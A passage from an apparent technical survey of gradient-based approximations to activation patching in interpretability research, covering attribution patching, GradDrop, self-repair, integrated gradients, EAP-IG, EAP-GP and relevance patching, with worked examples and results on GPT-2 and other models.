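If P is the clean distribution and Q the patched one, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the patched logits is Q − P. Before any patch, Q equals P, so the backward pass starts from a vector of zeros. Multiplying this vector by the derivatives at each later step of the pass gives a gradient of zero for every component. Rounding may produce tiny nonzero values, but a ranking based on them would be meaningless.

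The exact effects can still be substantial. For example, a model might choose between two names with a logit difference of 3.56, the average for GPT-2 small on IOI. A patch that lowers this difference by 2 produces a KL divergence of 0.107, and one that lowers it by 1 produces 0.019, although the gradient estimate is zero for both.

Syed and colleagues encountered this problem because KL divergence was the recommended metric for ACDC, an earlier method for finding circuits with exact patches. They used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference instead. Another solution is to take the gradient in the corrupted run and measure the divergence from the clean run, since Q and P then differ from the start. However, this estimates the effect of denoising, which is a different causal effect.

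Log probability has a milder version of the problem. With two possible answers, its slope with respect to the logit difference is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. At a logit difference of 3.56, the slope is 0.028. A patch that reduces the logit difference to zero lowers the log probability by 0.67, but the slope gives an estimated drop of 0.10, even if the rest of the model is linear.

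On a single prompt, this shrinks every component's estimate by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Over many prompts, the order can change because prompts on which the model is very confident contribute less to the average. Saturated attention damages a ranking more because it shrinks the estimates for only some components.

### Effects that nearly cancel

Cancellation can make the gradient miss a component even when no function is nearly flat. A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream that the final layer reads, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. Its total effect is the sum of the two.

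Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but overestimates the magnitude of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated indirect effect is −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Underestimating the magnitude by 10% would instead give a total of 0.19.

The indirect effect is nine times the size of the total effect, so a 10% error in it amounts to 90% of the total. Errors of 10% are common, so this can happen without anything unusual in the network. The mistake is serious only if the component matters, and a true effect of 0.10 may be important among individual neurons but negligible among attention heads.

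### Dropping one layer at a time

Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by repeating the backward pass with one layer removed each time. They call this GradDrop:

1. Run both prompts and store all the activations, as for ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer ℓ. During the backward pass, set the gradient with respect to that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, so that no gradient passes through the layer. The gradient that bypasses the layer through the residual stream remains.
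3. Multiply each component's gradient by its δ, and take the absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all L layers, add up the results and divide by L − 1.

For one prompt pair, the score is

(1 / (L − 1)) · Σ |δ·∇M₋ℓ|,

where ∇M₋ℓ is the gradient without layer ℓ and the sum runs over all layers. Setting a layer's gradient to zero amounts to assuming that the layer keeps its clean output during the patch. The divisor is L − 1 because removing the component's own layer always gives it a score of zero.

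In the example with effects of +1.00 and −0.99, suppose the indirect effect passes through one later layer of a 12-layer model. Removing that layer gives a score of 1.00, removing the component's own layer gives 0, and removing any of the other ten gives 0.01. These scores sum to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10, which matches the true effect only by coincidence. In a 48-layer model, the same component would get 0.031, three times the ordinary estimate but less than a third of the true effect. GradDrop can therefore move hidden components up the ranking, but its scores do not estimate Δ.

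GradDrop rarely lowers an important component's rank, because the total gradient is a sum over all paths to the output and removing a layer deletes only the paths through it. If only K later layers matter for a component, removing any other layer except the component's own leaves its estimate unchanged. The GradDrop score is therefore at least (L − K − 1)/(L − 1) times the ordinary score, where L is the number of layers. If three later layers matter in a 12-layer model, that is at least about 73% of the ordinary score.

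The method can miss components whose effects cancel within a single layer. If a component raises the metric by 5.0 through one neuron and lowers it by 4.9 through another in the same layer, removing the layer removes both effects, so no backward pass separates them.

GradDrop also takes much more computation than the softmax correction. It needs L additional backward passes, or the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 if the passes share the part between the output and the removed layer. With sharing, a 48-layer model needs the equivalent of 24.5 additional backward passes, which is about as much work as 49 forward passes, compared with four for the entire ordinary procedure.

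### Evidence for cancellation

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation caused the false negatives by dividing the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio above 1 means that indirect effects must oppose the direct one. For the three most serious neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected on the Barcelona prompt, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0 across all neurons and 0.77 across those with any direct effect.

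The two neurons with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 fit the explanation well. The ratio of 5.35 implies an opposing indirect effect at least 4.35 times the size of the total effect, so a 10% error in the indirect effect would change the estimated total by at least 44%. For the ratio of 12.2, a 10% error would change the estimate by more than the total effect itself.

The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect paths, which the ratio cannot detect. Neurons before the last token have no direct connection to the predicted answer. The direct evidence for the mechanism therefore comes from two neurons on one prompt pair, although GradDrop also reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged in the paper's other experiments.

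Near-cancellation depends on the sizes of the opposing effects, which vary from prompt to prompt. A component whose effects nearly cancel on one prompt pair may have a clear estimate on the next, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop only for single prompt pairs. For larger sets, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

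They also leave GradDrop out of their recommended method for edges. The connections that carry a component's effects get separate scores, so each score can be large even if the effects cancel.

### Self-repair as a source of cancellation

Language models contain many opposing indirect effects because later components often compensate for changes in earlier ones, a behavior called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it as the gap between a head's direct effect and the change in the model's output when the head is replaced. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3.

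*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains that two groups of heads in IOI compensate when the name movers are ablated. Backup heads attend more to "Mary", while negative heads attend less to it and so suppress it less. A name mover that promotes "Mary" therefore has a positive direct effect and a negative indirect effect, because promoting "Mary" makes the negative heads suppress it more.

Layer normalization is another cause. Removing a component's output usually shrinks the residual stream, and the normalization then scales up what remains. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, point out that ordinary gradients include this compensation, which lowers the component's score.

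Edin and colleagues also describe a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. If three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the head's output is 1. Suppressing the score of one of the first two positions moves its attention to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are suppressed.

The formula for the softmax correction shows why the gradient with respect to either score is zero. Each of the first two positions has gⱼ = ḡ because the only other position with any attention has the same value. The factor (gⱼ − ḡ) is therefore zero, even though the slope Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ) is at its maximum. Recomputing the softmax still gives an estimate of zero, which is correct because an exact patch of one score has no effect. Edin and colleagues still treat the low estimate as an error because they want to estimate the effect of changing several scores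 together, so they modify the softmax's backward pass.

Self-repair can lower a gradient estimate in two ways. It reduces the patch's true effect, which the estimate should reflect, and it creates large opposing effects, which make the estimate more sensitive to small errors. GradDrop increases component scores in both cases. If a later layer completely compensates for a patch, Δ is zero, but removing that layer from the backward pass reveals the direct effect. Kramár and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy for the way self-repair masks components, although a component with zero Δ is a false positive by their own definition of importance.

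### Can a bad estimate reveal a masked component?

Nanda argued that the linear approximation can be an advantage when the model compensates for a patch. The compensating heads change their attention nonlinearly, so they may cancel the patch's effect over the full step from one activation to the other but not at the start of the step, where the gradient is measured. The gradient would then be large, possibly with the wrong sign, for a component that an exact patch shows to be dispensable.

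Whether this works depends on the shape of the compensation. Let x be the output of a name mover, 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let m(x) be the logit difference. Nothing else changes between the runs, so the exact effect is m(1) − m(0) in both directions.

| Compensation | Exact effect | Estimate from clean run | Estimate from corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: m = x | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
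| Linear: m = x + 0.9(1 − x) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accelerating: m = x + 0.9(1 − x)² | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

With accelerating compensation, the backup hardly responds to the first small loss, so the clean gradient shows the head's full direct effect. The corrupted gradient is also large but has the wrong sign. Either gradient would identify the head as important, as Nanda expected. With linear compensation, the backup offsets 90% of even the smallest change, so the estimate is as low as the exact effect.

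Recent evidence suggests that much compensation is close to linear. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations step by step from the value for a true statement to the value for a matching false one, or the reverse, and at each step measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict.

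The contributions of 68 of the 81 neurons and other directions that could respond clearly rose or fell as the signal changed, and 52 of those 68 moved in the opposite direction to the signal. In the unmodified Gemma-2-9B, one neuron worked against the correct verdict, with a contribution of −2.1. Its contribution rose to +3.9 as the signal was removed and then reversed far beyond its normal range. Straight lines fitted at three points within the normal range predicted the contributions at two other points fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Layer normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

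The same pattern appeared in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these heads already push against the answer in the clean run, and that removing the signal reduces that push rather than switching the heads on.

If so, the clean gradient includes the compensation, and Nanda's argument fails for these heads. But Ahmad and colleagues did not compute gradients, and their lines fit contributions averaged over many prompts, so the response on a single prompt could be curved. In the four larger models, they also chose the directions because the directions were connected to words about truth and falsity, so other compensating components may behave differently.

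Even when the gradient flags a masked component, the usual next step, an exact patch, confirms that the component has little effect by itself. A researcher who is only removing false positives will then discard it. The flag becomes useful if the researcher also patches the component together with its possible backups, or compares its total effect with its direct effect. Kramár and colleagues note that direct effects are easy to compute for every component without a gradient approximation. But direct effects cannot reveal components that act only through others, such as the induction heads in IOI.

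## Averaging gradients along a path

Attribution patching misestimates the importance of saturated components because it uses the gradient at only one end of the path from the old activation to the new one. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and other researchers later adapted it to components inside the network.

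### The average slope gives the exact effect

As before, let m(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric a fraction t of the way through the patch. By the chain rule, m′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ)·δ. The fundamental theorem of calculus says that adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change, so

Δ = m(1) − m(0) = ∫₀¹ m′(t) dt = [∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt]·δ.

The expression in square brackets is the average gradient along the straight line from a to a + δ. Multiplying it by δ gives the patch's exact effect, however curved the metric is along that line. This holds even if the metric has kinks, such as the one in ReLU, as long as it has no jumps.

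In practice, researchers approximate the average from a few points along the path. For the attention weight whose relative score moves from −6 to 2, dividing the path into four equal steps and measuring the slope in the middle of each gives 0.007 at −5, 0.045 at −3, and 0.197 at both −1 and 1. Multiplying the average of these slopes by the path's length, 8, gives an estimated change of 0.890. The true change is 0.878, while using only the slope at −6 gives an estimate of 0.020.

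Where the samples lie within each step makes a large difference:

| Number of steps | Slope at the start of each step | Slope at the end of each step | Slope in the middle of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.840 | 1.071 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.955 | 0.890 |
| 8 | 0.820 | 0.923 | 0.882 |

Once the steps are short enough, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the start and end rules but divides the error of the midpoint rule by about four. With only one or two steps, accuracy is partly luck, and here one midpoint happens to give a smaller error than two.

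A single gradient at the midpoint is enough to remove the quadratic part of the error, because the effects of curvature before and after the midpoint cancel. In the network with m = a²/2, the slope halfway between 6 and 15 is 10.5, which gives the exact effect of 10.5 × 9 = 94.5. The Hessian correction removes the same term but needs a second derivative. For short steps, it leaves an error of about m‴/6, compared with m‴/24 for the midpoint. The midpoint can also be more accurate for long steps. For a step of 4 from zero on log σ, the true change is 0.675, the midpoint estimate is 0.477, and the Hessian-corrected estimate is zero.

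### Midpoint and base-point gradients in real models

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these rules on the last layer's output at the final token position. Only layer normalization and the final matrix come after this output, so replacing all of it produces exactly the total effect. This makes the error of any estimate easy to measure.

Their main comparison used test sets that contain every prompt pair in both orders. Averaging ordinary gradient estimates over such a set averages the slopes at the two ends of each pair, which is the trapezoid rule. Taking the gradient halfway between the two states is the midpoint rule. If m is the metric along the line between the states, the trapezoid estimate is off by about m‴/12 and the midpoint estimate by about −m‴/24, so the midpoint error should be half as large and have the opposite sign.

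The measurements matched this prediction closely. In 880 of the 882 combinations of task and model where neither error was zero, the two errors had opposite signs, and their median ratio was −0.52. Adding the trapezoid result to twice the midpoint result and dividing by three (Simpson's rule) should therefore give a better estimate, because the leading errors cancel. For the four-step sigmoid example, the trapezoid rule gives 0.853, the midpoint rule 0.890 and the combination 0.8777, which is within 0.001 of the true value.

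This is a mild test of the approximation, because little of the network follows the patched state. The midpoint estimate was typically within 4% of the total effect in each of the 13 models. (Tanyel and Ayvaz left a fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, out of this check because it compresses its final logits with another nonlinear function.) The relation between the two errors also need not hold for a single attention head, because swapping the prompts changes the input to the rest of the model, so the two directions measure different effects, the NIE and the PIE.

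### One component at a time

Integrating gradients along one component's path recovers that component's effect, but it takes more computation than measuring the effect directly, because each sampled point needs a forward and a backward pass and an exact patch needs only one forward pass. Zhang and Wang put the compute for integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

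The single-component version is still a useful check on software, because with enough points it must agree with the exact patch. It can also divide a known effect among the parts of a component, such as the entries of its activation vector. To save work across a whole model, however, many components have to share each pass, so they have to move along the path together.

### Moving the whole input

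Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made components share passes by blending the two prompts at the very start of the model. Their method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Let e be the clean prompt's token vectors and e′ the corrupted prompt's. The model runs on the blends

e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), for k = 1, 2, …, m,

and each run gets a backward pass. If d is the clean output of an edge's earlier component minus its corrupted output, the edge's score is

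d · (1/m) Σ ∇M(k/m),

where ∇M(k/m) is the gradient with respect to the later component's input on blend k. (Hanna and colleagues write the formula with a loss equal to −M and with the difference reversed, so the two minus signs cancel.) For component scores, the gradient is with respect to the component's own output.

All edges share the same m runs. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which makes the method about five times as slow as ordinary edge attribution patching. They tried up to 50 steps on three tasks and found that any number above two gave circuits of similar quality. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended 20 to 300 steps for scoring inputs. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer steps are enough because an accurate integral may not matter much for choosing edges, and because two matched prompts are probably closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as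 its baseline. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used ten steps.

### What the whole-input score estimates

The single-component path changes one activation and leaves the rest of the run as it was. EAP-IG changes everything at once, so adding steps does not make its scores converge on the effect of a patch.

The function g(s, t) from the definition of the interaction effect shows what they approach instead. Here s is how far the component has moved from corrupted to clean, and t is how far everything that bypasses it has moved, so t is 0 for the PIE and 1 for the NIE. Suppose that blending the input moves both at the same constant rate. With many steps, the score is then the average slope in the s direction along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If g has no terms beyond the second order, this equals

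PIE + ½INT = ½(NIE + PIE).

The same calculation gives the bypass a score of PDE + ½INT. The two scores add up to PIE + PDE + INT, the total effect. The diagonal path therefore splits the interaction evenly, which neither noising nor denoising does. In both the AND gate and the OR gate, each input scores ½, and the scores add up to the total effect of 1.

The even split depends on the shape of g. If Y = MB², the NIE is 1 and the PIE is 0, but the slope with respect to M is B², which averages ⅓ along the diagonal rather than the ½ that an even split would give.

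EAP-IG's choice of samples also shifts its score towards the NIE, because the blends include the clean prompt (k = m) but not the fully corrupted one. With five steps, B takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in the AND gate, so the score is 0.6 instead of 0.5. In the OR gate, the score is 0.4. A single run halfway between the prompts would give exactly 0.5 in both gates, but one sample could easily miss the steep part of a saturating function.

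Averaging the two contexts can help find heads that matter mainly in one of them. On IOI with three-name prompts, PIE ranks name mover 9.9 first, NIE ranks S-inhibition head 8.6 first, and each ranks the other's top head much lower. The two heads' averages are 1.43 and 0.60, respectively, so both would rank highly. But the average alone doesn't show that they matter in opposite contexts.

The average can also be much larger than the effect of an ordinary patch. Hanna and colleagues point out that EAP-IG makes KL divergence usable as a metric, because its gradient is zero on the clean prompt but not on the blends. Near its minimum, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose ten components each shift a logit by 0.1, and the metric is half the square of the total shift. Corrupting one component in the clean run changes the metric by 0.005, but its whole-input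 score approaches 0.05 because the other nine components are also partly corrupted along the path, so each further shift changes the metric more. The ten scores add up to 0.5, the effect of corrupting everything. They are therefore a sensible way to divide the total effect, but each one is a poor estimate of the effect of a single patch.

### Whether the scores add up

Even within one layer, EAP-IG scores generally don't add up to the total effect, because activations inside a network rarely change at a constant rate as the input changes. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1, the only component computes a = x², and the metric is a². The total effect is 1. The metric's slope with respect to a is 2a = 2x², which averages ⅔ along the path. The change in activation, d, is 1, so the score is ⅔.

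To fix this, multiply each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, and then add up the products. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a score of this kind, called conductance. If yⱼ are the activations of a complete layer, through which all information must pass, the chain rule gives

dM/dα = Σⱼ (∂M/∂yⱼ)·(dyⱼ/dα),

where α is the fraction of the input path covered. Integrating both sides shows that the layer's scores add up to the total effect. In a transformer, the heads of one layer are not a complete layer in this sense, because the residual stream carries information around them and must have its own share.

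Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it equals integrated gradients along the path that the layer's activations actually follow, and approximated it as

Σᵢ ∇M(xᵢ)·[y(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ₋₁)],

where xᵢ are successive points on the input path. EAP-IG already computes the activations at each blend, so switching to this formula would need no more than one additional forward pass, on the corrupted prompt, which the method runs anyway.

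Scores that add up correctly do not necessarily predict individual patches well. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with the drop in an image classifier's output when they disabled one filter at a time, using 100 photographs. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They argue that the test artificially favours the simple gradient because disabling one filter resembles taking a derivative. That objection is fair if the aim is to divide the whole prediction among components, but for estimating single patches, the higher correlation favours activation times gradient. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each score was tested on its own ten highest-scoring filters per image.

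Shrikumar and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the path method and the simple gradient when they disabled many neurons together. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they chose the 10% of neurons that differed most from their values on a black image and set them to those values. In the first layer, the mean error of the predicted effect was 457.9 with ten path steps, 458.5 with a hundred, and 457.3 with the simple gradient (gradient times difference). The path method took 564 seconds with ten steps, and the simple gradient took 14. The researchers warn against generalising from this, because the simple gradient fails under saturation. The result does show that averaging doesn't help where the slope hardly changes, and that it cannot correct errors that come from adding up scores for a subset of neurons.

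### How well EAP-IG predicts exact patches

Hanna and colleagues compared both gradient methods with exact noising patches of the edges in GPT-2 small on six tasks. EAP-IG's estimates had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and the correlation for ordinary edge attribution patching was always lower.

Other measures showed less improvement. EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller than the ordinary gradient's, and the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Over all edges, the ordinary gradient better reproduced the ranking from exact patching. EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching only on roughly the top 50 edges. Hanna and colleagues explain that EAP-IG still finds better circuits because these edges matter most for a circuit.

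Part of this pattern could arise because EAP-IG and noising target different quantities. Noising measures the NIE, and EAP-IG estimates something closer to the average of the NIE and the PIE, so its scores would differ from noising effects even if the integral were computed exactly. Comparing EAP-IG with the average of exact noising and denoising effects would show how much of the remaining error comes from the approximation.

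The simplest alternative does not use intermediate points at all. It averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs:

d·½[∇M(clean) + ∇M(corrupted)].

Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints is the trapezoid rule with one step, and it needs only two backward passes. It gives exactly ½ in both logic gates. It fails, as the ordinary gradient does, when the score is flat at both ends. For the attention weight moving from −6 to 6, it predicts a change of 0.03 instead of 0.995, while averaging the gradients at four midpoints predicts 0.960. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, EAP-IG found better circuits than this baseline only for subject–verb agreement. The close results on the other five tasks suggest that flat-ended scores had little influence on the circuits there.

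### Blending activations instead of inputs

Hanna and colleagues describe two other versions of EAP-IG that blend activations inside the network. The version from Marks and colleagues works through the model one attention block or MLP at a time. It sets the block's outputs to a mixture of their clean and corrupted values, and runs m passes for each block. When a block contains a single component, the rest of the run stays clean and the component's score approaches its NIE. When a block contains several components, they are blended together and their scores share any interaction between them. This version stays closer to the effect of a patch, but the number of passes grows with the depth of the model, and its circuits were about as good as those from EAP-IG.

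The version in Miller and colleagues' software needs only m passes because it blends every component's output at the same time. Each output becomes a mixture of the component's corrupted value and the value it computes in the current run. The inputs to a late component are already mixtures, so the blending compounds. In a chain of linear components that mixes the two values equally, the first output is halfway to its clean value, the second a quarter of the way and the third an eighth. Most late components therefore stay close to their corrupted values along the path. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG did better than this version on every task except IOI.

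### A path that avoids flat regions

*EAP-GP* changes the path rather than the number of samples. Its motivating example is an edge in the IOI task whose gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path, so some of EAP-IG's five samples contributed almost nothing.

Starting from the clean activation, the method chooses each new point by asking which small change would bring the model's output closest to its output with the corrupted activation. If G(γ) is the output when the activation is γ, and q is the gradient of ‖G(γ) − G(corrupted)‖² with respect to γ, the next point is

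γ − q/‖q‖.

The method averages the metric's gradients at k = 5 such points and multiplies the average by the same fixed activation difference as EAP-IG.

The metric barely changes along a flat stretch, so a contribution close to zero is correct there. Error arises only if too few samples land on the steep part. If each gradient is multiplied by the step taken at that point, every path between the same two activations gives the same effect for a single component. *EAP-GP* instead weights all its gradients equally, which overstates the effect if the points cluster where the slope is steep. For the sigmoid between −6 and 2, sampling at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 gives 1.365 instead of 0.878. The update rule also makes every step exactly one unit long, so it does not guarantee that the path reaches the corrupted activation.

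The evidence for the method is the quality of the circuits it finds. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits with about 2.5% of the edges. Faithfulness is the percentage of the model's behaviour that remains when all edges outside the circuit are corrupted. The first number is for EAP-IG and the second for *EAP-GP*.

| Task | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 62.5 → 80.1 | 69.5 → 72.9 | 81.3 → 83.0 |
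| Subject–verb agreement | 84.6 → 96.1 | 98.8 → 98.4 | 99.0 → 98.6 |
| Gender bias | 91.0 → 91.1 | 91.4 → 92.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Capitals and countries | 91.6 → 93.7 | 84.2 → 87.4 | 89.3 → 92.4 |
| Naming a category ("diamonds, and other …") | 55.6 → 67.2 | 69.9 → 79.6 | 88.7 → 93.6 |
| Greater-than | 99.5 → 99.0 | 94.0 → 97.9 | 98.6 → 99.1 |

*EAP-GP* did better in 14 of the 18 comparisons, but its large IOI gain in the smallest model nearly disappeared in the other two. The numbers for greater-than in GPT-2 small are uncertain, because another table in the paper lists different values at the same circuit size, 97.6 for EAP-IG and 99.8 for *EAP-GP*. On IOI in that model, scoring with *EAP-GP* took 233 seconds, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for ordinary edge attribution patching.

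Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which the paper attributes to unstable gradient directions near the corrupted activation. An estimate of an integral should become more accurate with more points, so this decline is another reason to treat the scores as a heuristic for choosing edges. The paper did not compare the scores with exact patches, so its results don't show that the new path estimates effects more accurately.

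### States the model never enters

A common objection to all these methods is that they rely on artificial states. A vector halfway between "Mary" and "Alice" is not the vector of any token, and we may learn little about how the model processes real text from its response to that vector. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list such unrealistic inputs among the common causes of misleading scores. They also argue that the choice of path is part of a score's meaning and that researchers should report it.

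The objection is weak for a single component, because the integral depends only on the metric at the two ends of the path. If the metric rises by 5 and falls back by 5 halfway along, the positive and negative slopes cancel out. Such a bump makes the average harder to estimate from a few samples, but it doesn't change the value the estimate converges to.

Exact patches also create artificial states, because even a patch from a real prompt mixes activations from two runs. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the residual stream at the adjective and verb of a film review. At two layers, this changed the output by 120% and 122% of the total effect, which is more than switching the whole prompt changed it. If intermediate points are rejected as unrealistic, a similar objection applies to the exact patches whose effects they help estimate.

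The objection is stronger when the whole input moves. The intermediate states still cannot affect the total, but they determine how it is divided among the components. In the AND gate, M scores 0 (its PIE) if the path restores M before B, and 1 (its NIE) if it restores B first. The diagonal path gives M a score of ½, but nothing about the four real corners of the square makes that division correct. If the model behaves unusually on blended prompts, the scores will reflect it.

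Averaging only the clean and corrupted gradients avoids blended prompts, and its good results in Hanna and colleagues' tests suggest that researchers often lose little by doing so. In other cases, people deliberately use the intermediate states. Cheng and colleagues studied steering vectors, which users add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case whether it refuses a request. Their path runs from the unsteered state to the steered one, and each point in between is the same model with weaker steering.

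## Changing the backward pass

Averaging gradients along a path takes several backward passes. Other methods need only one, but they replace the true derivatives of some operations with different values. The forward pass still computes the same activations and output. Most of these replacements treat a number the model computed, such as a normalization factor, as a constant.

### What the gradient of layer normalization leaves out

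Let v be the residual stream at one position after subtracting the mean of its entries, and let d be the number of entries. Layer normalization divides v by its standard deviation, σ = ‖v‖/√d. (The learned scale and shift that follow are linear, so they add no error.) If v changes by a small amount e, σ changes by σ(v·e)/‖v‖², and the quotient rule gives the change in v/σ:

(1/σ)·[e − v(v·e)/‖v‖²].

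The term after the minus sign is the part of e that is parallel to v. Subtracting it leaves only the part perpendicular to v, so the gradient is zero for any change parallel to v. This is correct because doubling every entry of v also doubles σ, which leaves the output unchanged. Nanda compares the operation to projecting a two-dimensional vector onto a circle.

The trouble starts when a patch replaces the whole stream. Going from v to v′ means taking v away and putting v′ in its place. Taking v away is a change parallel to v, so its estimated effect is zero, and

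∇M·(v′ − v) = ∇M·v′.

The estimate is the same as if the patch had added v′ to the old state without removing anything.

If a stream has two entries, normalization divides the vector by its length, and the metric is ten times the first normalized entry, then the metric at (3, 4) is 6.

| Patch | True change | Ordinary gradient | Factor held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) to (−3, 4) | −12 | −7.68 | −12 |
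| (3, 4) to (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (3, 4) to (3, 0) | 4 | 3.84 | 0 |

The first patch resembles a swap of the two names in IOI, because the metric changes sign and the vector keeps its length. The gradient then captures a fraction (1 + cos θ)/2 of the effect, where θ is the angle between the two states. This fraction is 64% here and would be 50% if the states were at right angles.

The usual remedy, shown in the last column, is to treat σ as a constant during the backward pass. Normalization then amounts to multiplying by 1/σ, and the estimate for the first patch is exact because both states have the same length.

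The other two rows show the errors that come from holding the normalization factor fixed. In the second, the patch only rescales the stream, which has no effect on the metric, but the fixed factor produces an estimate of 6. In the third, the patch removes an entry that the metric doesn't use directly. The metric still rises, because the first entry now makes up all of the vector, and the estimate misses this rise completely. If a component weakens a signal by writing a large vector elsewhere in the stream, it does so through the normalization factor, so the estimate would omit this effect.

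Holding the normalization factors constant therefore estimates the effect of the patch when every factor keeps its value from the base run. In Pearl's terms, this effect differs from Δ because it excludes the indirect effect through the factors. Researchers could measure the fixed-factor effect exactly by patching the component and restoring the base-run factors in the same run.

The derivation is exact only for the stream after the last block. At earlier points, the blocks that follow add their outputs before the next normalization, so a change that was parallel to the stream no longer is. Layer normalization also does not fully explain the bad whole-stream estimates, which were no better in the version of GPT-2 small that works without it.

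### Relevance patching, operation by operation

Relevance patching (RelP) holds the normalization factor constant and changes several other derivatives too. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. LRP works backwards from the output, and each layer shares out the amount it receives among its own inputs. Many of the rules aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer. An activation a gets the share a·ρ, where the coefficient ρ plays the part of the gradient. RelP keeps ρ but multiplies it by the change in activation:

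Δ ≈ ρ·δ.

Like attribution patching, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

| Operation | Rule | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | LN-rule | Hold the normalization factor constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Identity-rule | Write the function as x·Φ(x) and hold Φ(x) constant |
| Multiplication by a weight matrix | 0-rule | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Product of two activations in a gated MLP | Half-rule | Use half the ordinary gradient |
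| Attention | AH-rule | Hold the attention weights constant |

For GELU, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x; for SiLU, the sigmoid replaces Φ(x). The Half-rule applies only to the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, because GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated MLPs. The experiments did not use LRP's other rules for weight matrices, which reduce noise or favour positive contributions. They also omitted the AH-rule, so gradients through attention were computed as usual.

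The Identity-rule replaces GELU's slope at x with Φ(x), which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. These are its estimates for four changes in a neuron's input:

| Input moves | True change in output | Ordinary gradient | Identity-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.159 | −0.083 | 0.159 |
| From −1 to 1 | 1.000 | −0.167 | 0.317 |
| From 1 to −1 | −1.000 | −2.167 | −1.683 |
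| From −4 to 2 | 1.955 | −0.003 | 0.0002 |

GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so its true slope at −1 has the wrong sign for a patch that moves the input upwards. The rule gives the correct sign, and it is exact when the new input is zero. But it does not improve the estimate for the saturated neuron in the last row.

The Half-rule is also exact for a patch to zero. Edin and colleagues, who use the same rule in another method, explain it with an input X that is multiplied by 4 to make a query and by 5 to make a key. Their product is 20X², or 180 when X is 3. Setting X to zero therefore lowers the product by 180. The drop estimated from the gradient is 360, because the gradient includes the full effect of the change through both the query and the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct drop of 180.

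If X falls only to 2, however, the product drops by 100, and the ordinary estimate of 120 is closer than the halved estimate of 60. In this example, halving helps only when the new value is closer to zero than to the old value. The same problem affects the whole approach, because LRP was designed to share out an entire activation, which amounts to comparing it with zero, while a patch from a matched prompt usually inserts a value close to the old one. There is no general reason to expect these rules to predict the effect of such a patch better than the true derivative does.

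### How well RelP predicts patches

In practice they often do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP and attribution patching on the same IOI prompt pairs, with the names swapped within each pair and the logit difference as the metric. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with the exact effects, rounded to two decimal places, with attribution patching first.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
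|---|---|---|---|
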